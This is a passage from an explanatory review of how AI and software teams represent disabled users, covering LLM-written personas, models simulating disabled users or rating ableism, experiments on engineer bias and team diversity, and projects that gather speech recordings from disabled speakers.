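### Personas and disability simulations

A persona is a description of a fictional user's abilities, goals and habits that a team keeps in mind while designing. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) cites personas of people who sign, built around ranges of ability instead of diagnoses, and persona cards that helped reveal barriers for older people using home appliances. Making personas by hand takes a lot of work. A persona of a job applicant who stammers might have led the team with the interview tool to question its recorder's limit on silence, but only if the persona's writer knew that a stammer can cause long pauses.

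Teams can now have a language model write the personas, which is faster but can introduce stereotypes. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to write social media posts as people who were, for instance, blind, autistic or depressed, and compared them with Reddit posts in which disabled people introduced themselves. The models' posts were often unrealistically positive and played down hardship. The models also associated topics such as careers and entertainment more with non-disabled people. The study may somewhat exaggerate the gap, since people may be more likely to post on Reddit when they need support, and the models were not the latest. Still, a team that relied on such personas would probably underestimate the problems its users face.

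AI systems can still stereotype disabled people when they have richer source material. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that draws on retrieved documents to portray people with Down syndrome. The study found that stereotypes could come from the training data, the tone of the replies and even the design of the interface. Its findings came from ten caregivers and healthcare professionals, who may not notice everything that would offend a person with Down syndrome.

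In a disability simulation, designers try to experience an impairment, for example by wearing a blindfold or using a wheelchair for an hour. *Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) reports two experiments with undergraduates. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 60 students, some of them disabled, to activities simulating dyslexia or a hearing or mobility impairment. The other was a laboratory experiment with 50 students. The researchers measured mood, stereotypes, attitudes to interacting with disabled people, and willingness to help improve accessibility on campus. Participants reported more empathy afterwards, but they were also more distressed and their attitudes hadn't improved.

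Simulating a disability can mislead designers because it reproduces the first few minutes of an impairment without the skills people acquire later. The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017) describes an experiment in which about half of the students who had worn a blindfold thought blind people have trouble living independently, compared with about a third of the others. A designer who drew the same conclusion might build a simplified product, when blind people mainly need the ordinary product to work with a screen reader.

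Simulations can reveal some physical barriers, such as a step or a control that a wheelchair user can't reach. They are of little use for impairments that are hard to imitate with a prop. The University of Illinois' *Our Stance on Empathic Modeling/Disability Simulations/Immersive Experiences* notes that 75–80% of the students its disability office serves have invisible disabilities. None of these sources measured whether designers who had done a simulation built better products, so a practical benefit is possible but unproven.

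Software can simulate impairments more narrowly, without anyone pretending to be disabled. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to turn assumptions about how a neurodivergent person might use an interface into rules that designers can inspect and change. Its developers say it is for examining those assumptions and cannot replace participants. That limit seems sensible, because a designer can discover that two assumptions conflict and still not know which one is true.

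### Language models in the role of disabled users

A team can also skip the written persona and ask a model to behave like a disabled user. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026), a researcher at Netflix, compared models' answers with those of real people. One test used data from 56 people with low vision whose smallest readable print researchers had already measured. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI received each person's eye-chart result, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis, and had to read sentences as that person would.

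The models mostly stopped reading at the print size from the person's eye-chart result. Copying that result would have predicted people's reading at least as well, with an average error of about one and a half chart lines. Macular disease damages the centre of the retina, so a person may recognise single letters but be unable to read sentences of the same size. Even when given the diagnosis, the models read smaller print than people with the disease could, so a team that trusted them might approve text that is too small.

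In another test, Chen told 14 models that they had blurred vision and showed them clear photographs. At the most severe level of blur, people could only guess what the photographs showed, but the models still named 84–98% of the objects correctly. When Chen blurred the photographs themselves, every model did worse, and seven declined about as much as people did. Adapting colours to a type of colour blindness also worked much better than telling a model that it was colour-blind. When a team can reproduce an impairment in an image, changing the image is therefore more promising than describing the impairment to the model. But a filter that imitated low vision worked only on average, and was worse than the eye chart at predicting what an individual could read.

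The models also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In one study, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. The models chose two lines whichever group they were simulating, so a team that asked them only about deaf viewers would have got the right answer by luck.

Asking a model what disabled people would find difficult works better than asking it to pretend to be disabled. When Chen asked the three leading models to estimate how many objects people with blurred vision would recognise, they predicted 80–98% of the real loss in recognition. A team could use such estimates to decide what to test, but not as measurements. Chen concludes that a persona can point to a possible barrier, but only people with the impairment can show whether it is real.

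Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start and complained less when a conversation went wrong, and those that rated the service often gave it higher ratings than people did. The study wasn't about disability, but a cooperative simulated user is unlikely to show what happens when somebody needs a long time to answer or gives up.

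### Language models as judges of ableism

Teams also use models to judge whether a text would offend disabled people. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people, four language models and three toxicity filters rate them on a ten-point scale. The averages were:

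| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity filters | 3.3 to 4.0 | Not rated | Not rated |

The filters did badly, but the ableism ratings from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama were on average closer to disabled people's ratings than non-disabled people's were. A team without disabled members might therefore do better to ask one of these models than to trust its own judgement.

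Even when their average ratings are similar, models and disabled people can disagree about individual comments. The correlation between their toxicity ratings of ableist comments was only about 0.36 to 0.51. The models did worst on remarks that sound kind. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.7 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8. Claude made the opposite mistake with a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. It rated the comment 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people rated it 1.3. A website that used such ratings to remove comments would silence people who object to ableism.

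Forty other disabled people assessed the models' explanations and often found them generic, clinical or judgemental. When asked about the claim that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines, Claude wrote vaguely about misunderstanding disability. A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight, which a team reading only Claude's answer wouldn't learn.

The comparison has weaknesses. Phutane and colleagues defined toxicity and ableism for the human raters but not for the models, which could explain some of the disagreement. All the disabled raters lived in the United States, and they disagreed with each other about some comments. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But in a later test of language models' hiring conversations, four detection tools flagged none of the ableist remarks, which suggests that polite prejudice was still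 hard for automated tools to recognise.

### When recruiting people is slow or costly

Payments to participants need not be the main expense. Huq and colleagues found their blind testers through a mailing list for blind professionals and gave each a $60 gift card for 90 minutes, $180 in total. Phutane and colleagues paid up to $10 for a 15-minute survey. At the company Moharana and colleagues studied, the obstacles were approval procedures, tight schedules and the need to justify including a "niche" group. A company can remove many of these obstacles before a project starts, although people with rare impairments will remain hard to find.

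Substitutes for disabled testers are better suited to tests that must be repeated constantly. A team that changes its product every day can't ask blind people to test each version, but it can run an automated checker overnight and stop a release if a label has disappeared. It can also use simulated users to detect whether an update has changed how the system behaves.

Substitutes can also save participants' time. If a team first fixes the missing labels that a checker finds, blind testers can spend their 90 minutes on problems it couldn't find. In *UXAgent* (2025), professional researchers tried planning usability studies with simulated users and thought they were "not like real humans" but "very helpful" for improving the study design. A model can also preselect abusive comments so that disabled people read fewer of them.

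Teams that use a substitute for disabled testers risk relying on it to decide that a product is ready. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of tools that use language models to find or fix accessibility problems, found that many developers had tested their tools on themselves, students or other developers. Fewer had involved disabled users, usually in small numbers. A team that buys such a tool because it can't recruit disabled people may therefore be relying on one that wasn't tested with them.

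## Experiments on reminders, training data and team diversity

Companies use reminders, written rules and diverse teams to help engineers notice whom a system might harm. Researchers can test these measures by giving many engineers the same task, changing one condition and comparing the results. One field experiment tested several of these measures. It checked for gender bias rather than bias against disabled people, but some of the reasons each measure worked or failed probably apply to both.

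### A field experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts job applicants' maths performance from biographical details in their applications. The engineers ran their programs on 20,000 people who weren't in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew these people's real scores because they had all taken a standardised test in an OECD survey. The researchers also had the programs assess applicants who were identical except for gender.

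About 80% of the engineers did the task as graded homework for a university machine learning course. The researchers recruited another 60 through an online freelancing platform. They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups and varied the incentives for doing well within each group.

| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None | Baseline |
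| Better data | Sample without the selection problem | None | Largest reduction in bias |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical note that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because of lower variance |
| Reminder and advice | Biased sample | The same note and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting a skewed sample | Less bias if engineers understood the advice, but most didn't follow it |

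A biased sample leaves out some kinds of people. For example, a company may have test scores only for people it hired, so its data shows little about how well the applicants it rejected would have done. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when the data was good. Something similar could happen with speech recognition, because engineers who have no recordings of atypical speech can't tell whether their work on it has helped, and so have little reason to do it.

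The reminder reduced variance (how widely the errors scatter) but not bias (how far off the predictions are on average). Suppose an applicant scored 250 and five engineers predict 220, 225, 230, 235 and 240. After a reminder, they might work more carefully and predict 228, 229, 230, 231 and 232. These predictions are closer together and slightly more accurate overall, but still 20 points too low on average. A general warning about excluding disabled people could similarly make engineers more careful without telling them that a recorder's limit on silence cuts off people who stammer.

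Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias. But most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The advice drew on methods such as giving some records more weight and creating artificial records of underrepresented people. If disabled people make up 4% of a dataset and 16% of the population, a program can count each of their records about four times. But a company can't do this for people who use sign language if it has no records of them.

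The finding about data supports Dainow and Brey's decision to make representative data a firm requirement. But even a sample that matches the population exactly would include very few people with a condition as rare as dysarthria. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point about small ethnic groups, for whom a representative sample can lead to worse predictions. Better data for many disabled people would therefore have to include far more of them than their share of the population.

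### Codes of ethics and written rules

A code of ethics is a more detailed kind of reminder. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends as a basis for ethical decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Some read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

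The code had no significant effect on how students or professionals responded to any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software in diesel cars lowered emissions only when it detected a test. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 said they would build software that evades a test, compared with 21 of 56 who hadn't seen it.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because with groups of this size, the code would have had to change the answers of roughly a quarter of the professionals for the researchers to be fairly sure of detecting it. The comparison was also weak, because participants who didn't see the code had still read that their company valued ethics. Several studies in other fields have found that people make fewer unethical choices when they have a code, though others found no effect.

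The participants' task was also easier than in a real project, because the researchers had already identified the ethical problem. A developer who sets a recorder to stop after four seconds of silence doesn't face two options with obvious moral stakes. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a code helps people notice a problem, which is usually the harder part when the problem affects disabled people.

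A concrete story may help more than a principle. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned that they recognised the Dieselgate story. None of them had been willing to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students, and the difference was statistically significant. But students who follow news of such scandals may care more about ethics anyway. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw the parallels between their own work and well-known cases. Teams could try this with disability, for instance by learning about a hiring tool that rejected applicants because of their speech, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work.

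Developers now also write rules for AI coding agents, which don't need persuading but may not follow instructions reliably. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files for these agents from 8,893 open-source projects. Two language models sorted the files by ethical principle, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand. About 39% of the files contained a rule related to ethics, most often a requirement that a human approve the agent's actions. Only 5.6% contained a rule about fairness.

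Gao and colleagues read 93 of the fairness files closely. In 32% of them, developers asked for specific features for disabled users, such as keyboard navigation or text descriptions of images. In 32%, including some of the same files, they made accessibility part of the routine, for instance by requiring that code pass an automated check. This suggests that between 2% and 4% of all the files mention accessibility. None of the 93 concerned discrimination or bias, so an agent building a hiring tool might be told to label the buttons but not to check how the tool scores applicants with a speech impairment.

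The study didn't test whether agents obey these rules. The accessibility instructions that Huq and colleagues tried changed what agents built but sometimes broke other features. Some mechanisms work whether or not an agent follows instructions. A hook, for example, is a script that runs automatically at a set point and can stop an agent from going further. But Gao and colleagues found no fairness rules in the 334 hooks and 1,083 settings files they collected.

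### Why mixed pairs made smaller errors

Cowgill and colleagues also examined whether some groups of engineers wrote less biased programs than others. Among the engineers, 29% were women and about 5% were Black or Latino. They also took a psychological test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on this test wrote less biased programs. VentureBeat, a technology news site, nevertheless ran a headline on the study calling white men the worst at reducing AI bias.

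Engineers from the same demographic group made correlated errors, particularly engineers of the same gender. If one man's program overestimated a certain applicant, another man's program was likely to do so too. The researchers therefore got more accurate results when they averaged the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program than when they averaged those of two men's programs.

A short formula explains this result. Suppose that two programs share a bias, b, and that each also makes errors of its own. These errors have variance s² and a correlation of r between the two programs. The average squared error of one program is b² + s². If the team averages the two predictions, it becomes:

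b² + s²(1 + r)/2

Averaging doesn't shrink the bias term, because the average of two numbers that are both 10 too low is also 10 too low. The programs' own errors partly cancel out when they are in opposite directions. The variance of the average of these errors is a quarter of s² + s² + 2rs², which simplifies to the second term in the formula.

For example, let b be 10 and s be 20. These numbers are invented.

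| Prediction | Correlation r | Squared error from bias | Squared error from variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | – | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Average of two similar engineers' programs | 0.8 | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Average of two different engineers' programs | 0.4 | 100 | 280 | 380 |
| Average of two programs with unrelated errors | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Diversity reduces the total by lowering r, but averaging even a hundred programs with unrelated errors would leave the 100 that comes from bias. A blind spot that everyone shares is part of b. If a man and a woman on a team are both unaware that a stammer can cause long silences, both their programs will underrate applicants who stammer, and so will the average.

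A team member who knows about the problem could reduce b. If one program scores applicants who stammer 10 points too low and the other scores them correctly, their average score is 5 points too low, and the bias term falls from 100 to 25. If the two engineers discussed the problem and both corrected their programs, the term would fall to zero. However, the experiment doesn't show that disabled engineers would write less biased programs, and it found no such advantage for women or minorities.

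Averaging also works only when a team has several predictions to combine. But a team makes one decision about how long a recorder waits and one about whether applicants can type their answers. If its members proposed waits of three, four and five seconds and took the average, the recorder would still cut off someone who needs ten.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against concluding from this experiment that diverse teams don't reduce bias. They say diversity can help because people with different lives may know different things, and because a mixed group may share and question information more thoroughly in discussion. The engineers in the experiment worked alone, so they couldn't discuss the problem. They also had little chance to use what they knew, because the researchers had already fixed the goal, the measure of success and the variables, and had disguised the variables' names. For example,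 an engineer who thought a maths score was a poor way to choose staff couldn't choose a different one.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge that many companies give engineers work that is just as tightly defined. In such a company, a disabled engineer might have no more influence on bias than anyone else. Hiring disabled engineers therefore probably does more for a product if they help choose its goal and data.

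### Pairs that chose features for a bank

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, studied an earlier and less restricted stage of development, where people can discuss what to build. They paired 54 software engineering students at random, and each pair spent about an hour rating the priority of features for an AI system that would help a fictional bank decide on loans. The scale ran from one, meaning very low or don't build it, to four. Eight features were fair, such as considering other kinds of data for customers with little credit history. Eight could cause unfairness, such as singling out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and eight were neutral.

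Afterwards, the students privately filled in a form about themselves. The researchers then compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student was LGBTQIA+ with the 14 pairs in which both were heterosexual.

| Average number per pair | At least one LGBTQIA+ student | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Unfair features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
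| Fair decisions in total, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Wrong decisions, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The LGBTQIA+ pairs were better at rejecting unfair features, but the heterosexual pairs were better at prioritising fair ones. A wrong decision means rejecting a fair feature or giving an unfair one top priority. The gap in wrong decisions between the two groups is equivalent to about two of the heterosexual group's 224 ratings. The reported averages don't add up exactly, since they imply 225 ratings by the 14 heterosexual pairs instead of 224.

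The paper's title is therefore much stronger than its evidence. Magalhães and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance because they had too few pairs. They decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, because this produced two groups of similar size. Since the groups weren't randomly assigned, they may have differed in other ways. The researchers also didn't compare how the groups rated the neutral features, which would have helped to show whether the LGBTQIA+ pairs gave lower ratings in general.

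The written comments suggest that LGBTQIA+ and heterosexual pairs reasoned differently. The LGBTQIA+ pairs wrote more about inclusion and discrimination and described debating their choices, while the heterosexual pairs wrote more about the project's value and practical matters. But one LGBTQIA+ pair also mentioned the bank's profit, and one heterosexual pair wrote about respecting human rights.

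No team can include someone with every impairment, so disabled people would benefit if experiencing one kind of exclusion made people more alert to others. The loan task partly tested this, because some of the unfair features concerned income rather than sexual orientation, but the numbers are too small to draw a conclusion. One LGBTQIA+ pair wrote that the features that directly affected gender and diversity were the easiest to judge, which may mean that people mostly notice problems close to their own experience.

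The form also included questions about disability and neurodivergence, but the paper doesn't compare pairs on either. Magalhães and colleagues plan to study gender next and then ethnicity, but they mention disability as a possible extension.

They based their task on an experiment by their co-author Bimpe Ayoola and others, which gave software engineering students personas and maps of a system's stakeholders. In that experiment, personas led the students to give antisocial features lower priority.

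### Teams with a disabled member

The clearest accounts of a disabled colleague changing an AI project come from interviews. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) studies four projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal, using accounts from 25 professionals, two of them disabled and four neurodivergent. One project used deep learning to translate sign language in real time. A participant said that involving a deaf person "completely changed the way we worked". Another said that a deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system instead of treating accessibility as a side issue. A third thought that without deaf people the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem.

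Participants reported similar effects with other conditions. One said that planning to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions in the team had led to fairer training data. Another described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. One participant warned that ethics reviews can become superficial when a team has no real diversity.

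These accounts show how a disabled colleague can help, but not how often or by how much. All four projects were at one company, and the study didn't compare them with similar projects by less diverse teams. Nobody reported any disadvantages of diversity, although earlier research has found that it can cause conflict and communication problems. The researchers suggest that participants may have given socially desirable answers because they weren't anonymous. The description of the data is also inconsistent. Three participants answered in writing, and the shortest interview lasted 23 minutes, so recordings of the other 22 participants should total more than eight hours, but the paper reports 4 hours and 49 minutes.

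Sign language translation is also an especially favourable case because deaf people are its intended users, so a deaf colleague's knowledge is relevant from the start. A deaf engineer would find it harder to have as much influence on a bank's loan software, where colleagues may not expect deafness to matter.

A teaching experiment at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in the United States did compare student teams with and without a disabled member. RIT's *Evaluating Methods for Teaching Accessibility in University Computing-Degree Programs* describes five versions of a required course in which teams designed software or a website:

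- the ordinary course
- the course with a week of lectures on accessibility
- a team project related to accessibility or inclusion
- a project in which students also met a disabled user
- a project with a disabled student as a full member of the team

*Comparison of Methods for Teaching Accessibility in University Computing Courses* (Zhao, Mande and colleagues, 2020) reports survey results from more than 400 students in 29 classes. Students answered the same survey before the course, immediately afterwards, and 18 to 24 months later. It measured how likely they were to consider disabled people in a design scenario, how much they knew about barriers and assistive technology, and whether they knew how to program accessible software. Immediately after the course, students who had attended the lectures, done the accessibility project or met a disabled user had improved on all three measures.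 Those with a disabled teammate had improved significantly only in programming knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations. Nearly 5% of RIT's students are deaf or hard of hearing, so many participants already knew deaf people and had less to learn from a deaf teammate. Some deaf students also did the accessibility testing themselves, so their hearing teammates didn't get to practise it. Colleagues in a company might likewise leave accessibility to the one disabled engineer.

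Almost all the gains had disappeared 18 to 24 months later. Only students who had done an accessibility project without a disabled user or teammate still had significantly better programming knowledge, and that result is based on 29 students. In data from the first three years, students who had a disabled teammate also kept their gain in knowledge, so the result for that group is less settled. A single course or training day is unlikely to prepare an engineer for years of work.

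The RIT surveys measured what students knew and thought, not whether their software worked better for disabled people. A company or university could test that without an enormous study. If 80% of teams without a deaf member built a product with a serious barrier for deaf users, and having a deaf member reduced this to 50%, a study with about 40 teams of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RIT's 400 students would have been enough for 80 teams of five, but most companies would find it harder than RIT to recruit 40 deaf engineers. Deaf testers would need to try all 80 products without knowing which teams had built them.

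## Ways of involving disabled people and what they have changed

Disabled people's roles in AI projects can range from recording their voices to running the project. Most of the measured improvements come from projects where disabled people supplied data. There is much less evidence of what changes when they also make decisions.

### Six roles, from supplying data to leading a project

Data contributors have the least influence. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois collects recordings from people whose speech differs because of Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, a stroke or another condition. About 2,000 people had sent in recordings by the end of September 2025. According to Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment page for people who have had a stroke, each person records 600 samples in about seven hours and earns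 up to $180. Contributors decide whether to take part, and the researchers consulted community members about what people should record, according to Neuroscience News' *Improving Voice Recognition for People with Speech Disabilities*. But Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund the project, get the data first and decide what to build with it.

Testers try out something that already exists. Ten stroke patients in Mexico, for example, rated a robotic hand device in the last phase, after engineers had decided what it was for and how it worked. Testers may also be too lenient. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the deaf scholar De Meulder's warning that many deaf people have put up with poor interpreters all their lives. They may treat a signing avatar as one more style they have to learn, and a team that asked them only whether they could follow it might conclude it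 was good enough.

Waters (2026), in *AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation for accessibility*, proposes testing AI systems from the start of a project through to release by involving disabled users, running field trials and deliberately trying to make the system fail. Waters collected no new data and used case studies only as illustrations, so the paper can't show how much this testing would help.

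Advisers can influence a project's direction, but somebody else decides whether to follow their advice. SignON, an EU-funded project on translating between signed and spoken languages, had groups of deaf and hard-of-hearing people as partners. Loughrey, Brosens and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on SignON, write in *Towards equitable artificial intelligence for deaf and hard of hearing* that these partners gave essential guidance during the project, but don't name a decision that the guidance changed.

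Co-designers help make decisions, though often about only one part of a system. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) developed rules for labelling recordings of stuttered speech, which is a decision in the data phase. They first discussed existing labels in interviews with two AI professionals who stutter. Professionals who stutter and speech therapists then tried out draft rules on recordings and revised the rules. Finally, people who stutter reviewed the labels on their own speech.

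The resulting rules tell annotators to pay attention to breathing and pauses. They also warn against cutting out the parts of a recording that contain no speech, a common practice in training speech recognisers. A stretch that may look empty to a fluent engineer can be the moment when a person who stutters is stuck on a word. This advice could have helped the team whose interview recorder stopped after four seconds of silence.

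Disabled employees can speak up about decisions that nobody thought to ask outsiders about. In the sign language project in Brazil and Portugal, a deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system. That decision belongs to the design phases, where ethics by design gives outsiders almost no role. But employment doesn't guarantee influence. At the large software company that Moharana and colleagues studied, disabled staff improved products partly through work outside their official roles.

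Disabled people have the most influence when they lead the project. StammerTalk, a grassroots community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, recorded speech from 72 people to make speech AI more inclusive. Li and Wu, researchers at the nonprofit AImpower.org, describe how its members kept control over their data. People who stutter chose to record unscripted conversation and dictated voice commands because they use speech technology most often in those situations. They or their allies also conducted the interviews.

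Even in this project, people who stutter didn't control every phase. Professional annotators who don't stutter labelled the recordings, and one researcher who stutters reviewed the labels.

### How much influence participants usually have

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined how much say participants get in AI projects, not only those concerning disability. They collected 80 papers that described their methods as participatory and interviewed 12 people who had written them. For each project they asked why the team wanted participation, what was open to discussion, who took part and in what form. They then rated the answers on a four-step scale: consulting people, including them in discussions, collaborating with them and letting them own the process.

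| What participants could do, or how they took part | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Influence the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |

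Participants in most of these projects could therefore have pointed out an unlabelled button, but not a goal that put them at a disadvantage. The zero is partly a result of how the researchers built the sample, because a team that participants had persuaded not to use AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The other figures may be too favourable as a guide to AI in general, because all 80 teams chose to call their work participatory.

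The interviews help explain the low numbers. Company managers set targets and deadlines before anybody had spoken to participants. University researchers needed quick publications, often planned projects around a single semester, and couldn't rely on funding for longer ones. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". In some projects, user research specialists did all the talking to participants, and an engineer recalled that "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

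Some teams used proxies instead of the people concerned. Teachers stood in for children, and actors played patients to help design a health counselling bot. One company looked for employees with a similar background to the target group. Other teams trained a model on participants' preferences and let it vote for them. Delgado and colleagues warn that such models become outdated. In a project on distributing resources, participants at first favoured what was close to them but later gave more weight to poverty, so a model trained on their first answers would have represented views they no longer held. Simulated disabled users may also represent people who never expressed a preference.

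Newer reviews focus more on disability but don't repeat this count, so they can't show whether participants have gained influence since. Kaboré and colleagues' six studies out of 93 suggest that health researchers seldom even consult disabled people. *Cripping AI* argues that AI teams usually limit disabled people to supplying data or giving feedback afterwards. Tang, Li and Wu examine data labelling, a stage that reviews tend to overlook. Of the eight datasets of stuttered speech they compare, only two involved anyone who stutters in creating or checking the labels.

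Loughrey and colleagues want deaf people on every team that works on machine translation of signed languages, which would require training many more deaf researchers. They quote De Meulder's view that without such changes, co-creation risks "merely paying lip service to deaf communities".

### What recordings from disabled speakers have changed

The best before-and-after figures come from speech recognition. When the Speech Accessibility Project began, the largest database of atypical speech contained recordings of 16 people, all with cerebral palsy. The project's first published result, *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024), reported that a model trained on speech from people with Parkinson's disease transcribed similar speech 30% more accurately than a model without that training.

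In January 2025, the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announced that Microsoft had used its recordings to improve the Azure speech service. Accuracy improved by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. The announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how accurate the service now is. Microsoft also ran its usual tests on typical speech to check that the new data hadn't made the service worse for other customers.

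Later that year, 22 teams competed to build the best speech recogniser with the project's data. The Speech Accessibility Project reported that the winners, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, got about 8% of words wrong on one test and 6% on another. Existing open-source tools got about 18% and 15% wrong.

A second challenge in 2026 covered a wider range of speech and had a separate track for live transcription. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, entered a public recogniser that they had trained further on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people. It got 11.7% of words wrong on the hidden test, compared with 21.5% for the organisers' baseline. This error rate is higher than the first winner's, but the speakers in the second challenge were more varied.

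Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model on 124 people whose voices it had not been trained on. They grouped these people by how many characters Whisper got wrong. The table covers only sentences that were not in the training data, and it gives the rate of wrong characters, which is usually lower than the rate of wrong words.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Errors before training | Errors after training | Share of errors removed |
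|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people for whom recognisers worked worst gained the most. Yet the trained model still got almost a third of their characters wrong, 16 times as many as for the people it worked best for, so many of their sentences are probably useless. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use the system in practice.

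The results from Nguyen and colleagues also show how easily a team could overstate its progress. Contributors to the project often read the same sentences, so a test can include sentences the model was trained on. When they counted all recordings, most of which were of familiar sentences, the error rate for the worst-understood group fell by 71%, from 56.4% to 16.4%, compared with a 41% fall for new sentences. The effect would be useful in a system with a few fixed commands. The makers of a household robot could collect recordings of many people saying "stop" and expect it to recognise that word much better than a new sentence.

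Recordings from a single person can also substantially improve speech recognition for that person. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber and Kernahan (2026) adapted Whisper to one person with dysarthria, who read aloud for 92 hours. The first 1.4 hours brought the word error rate on read sentences down to 15.8%, and 22.5 hours brought it to 10.7%. The remaining data lowered it by only one more percentage point, to 9.7%.

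The speaker also used the system as a phone app and corrected its mistakes, which produced another 8.8 hours of recordings. On a test made from such corrections, the error rate fell from 16.1% with 22.5 hours of read speech to 7.8% with all the data. Everyday use may have taught the model things that reading aloud had not, but the figures don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the extra reading.

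*Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reports that speech-to-text models trained further on typical speech alone still made many errors with severe dysarthria, while those trained on disabled speakers' recordings made far fewer. Adding recordings of the same speaker from before the illness generally didn't help. Adding artificial dysarthric speech did help, and the best results came from combining it with real recordings.

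A company could use paid recordings to make these gains, including halving its error rate, without asking contributors for their opinions or giving them a say in what the system was for. Still, the project might not have obtained the recordings without disability organisations. Their employees often mentored participants and helped them get started, and the project's leader, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, said in a Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announcement that the organisations gave the researchers the credibility they needed.

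### What has changed when disabled people shared decisions

Disabled people have changed labels, tasks and goals, but hardly anyone has measured what those changes did for users. One example of changed labels comes from Sep-28k, the largest public collection of English stuttered speech, which has more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Its annotators learned from written descriptions and sample clips, but apparently didn't stutter. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.62 for repeated words and only 0.11 for drawn-out sounds. Two researchers working from the perspective of people who stutter reviewed 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter.

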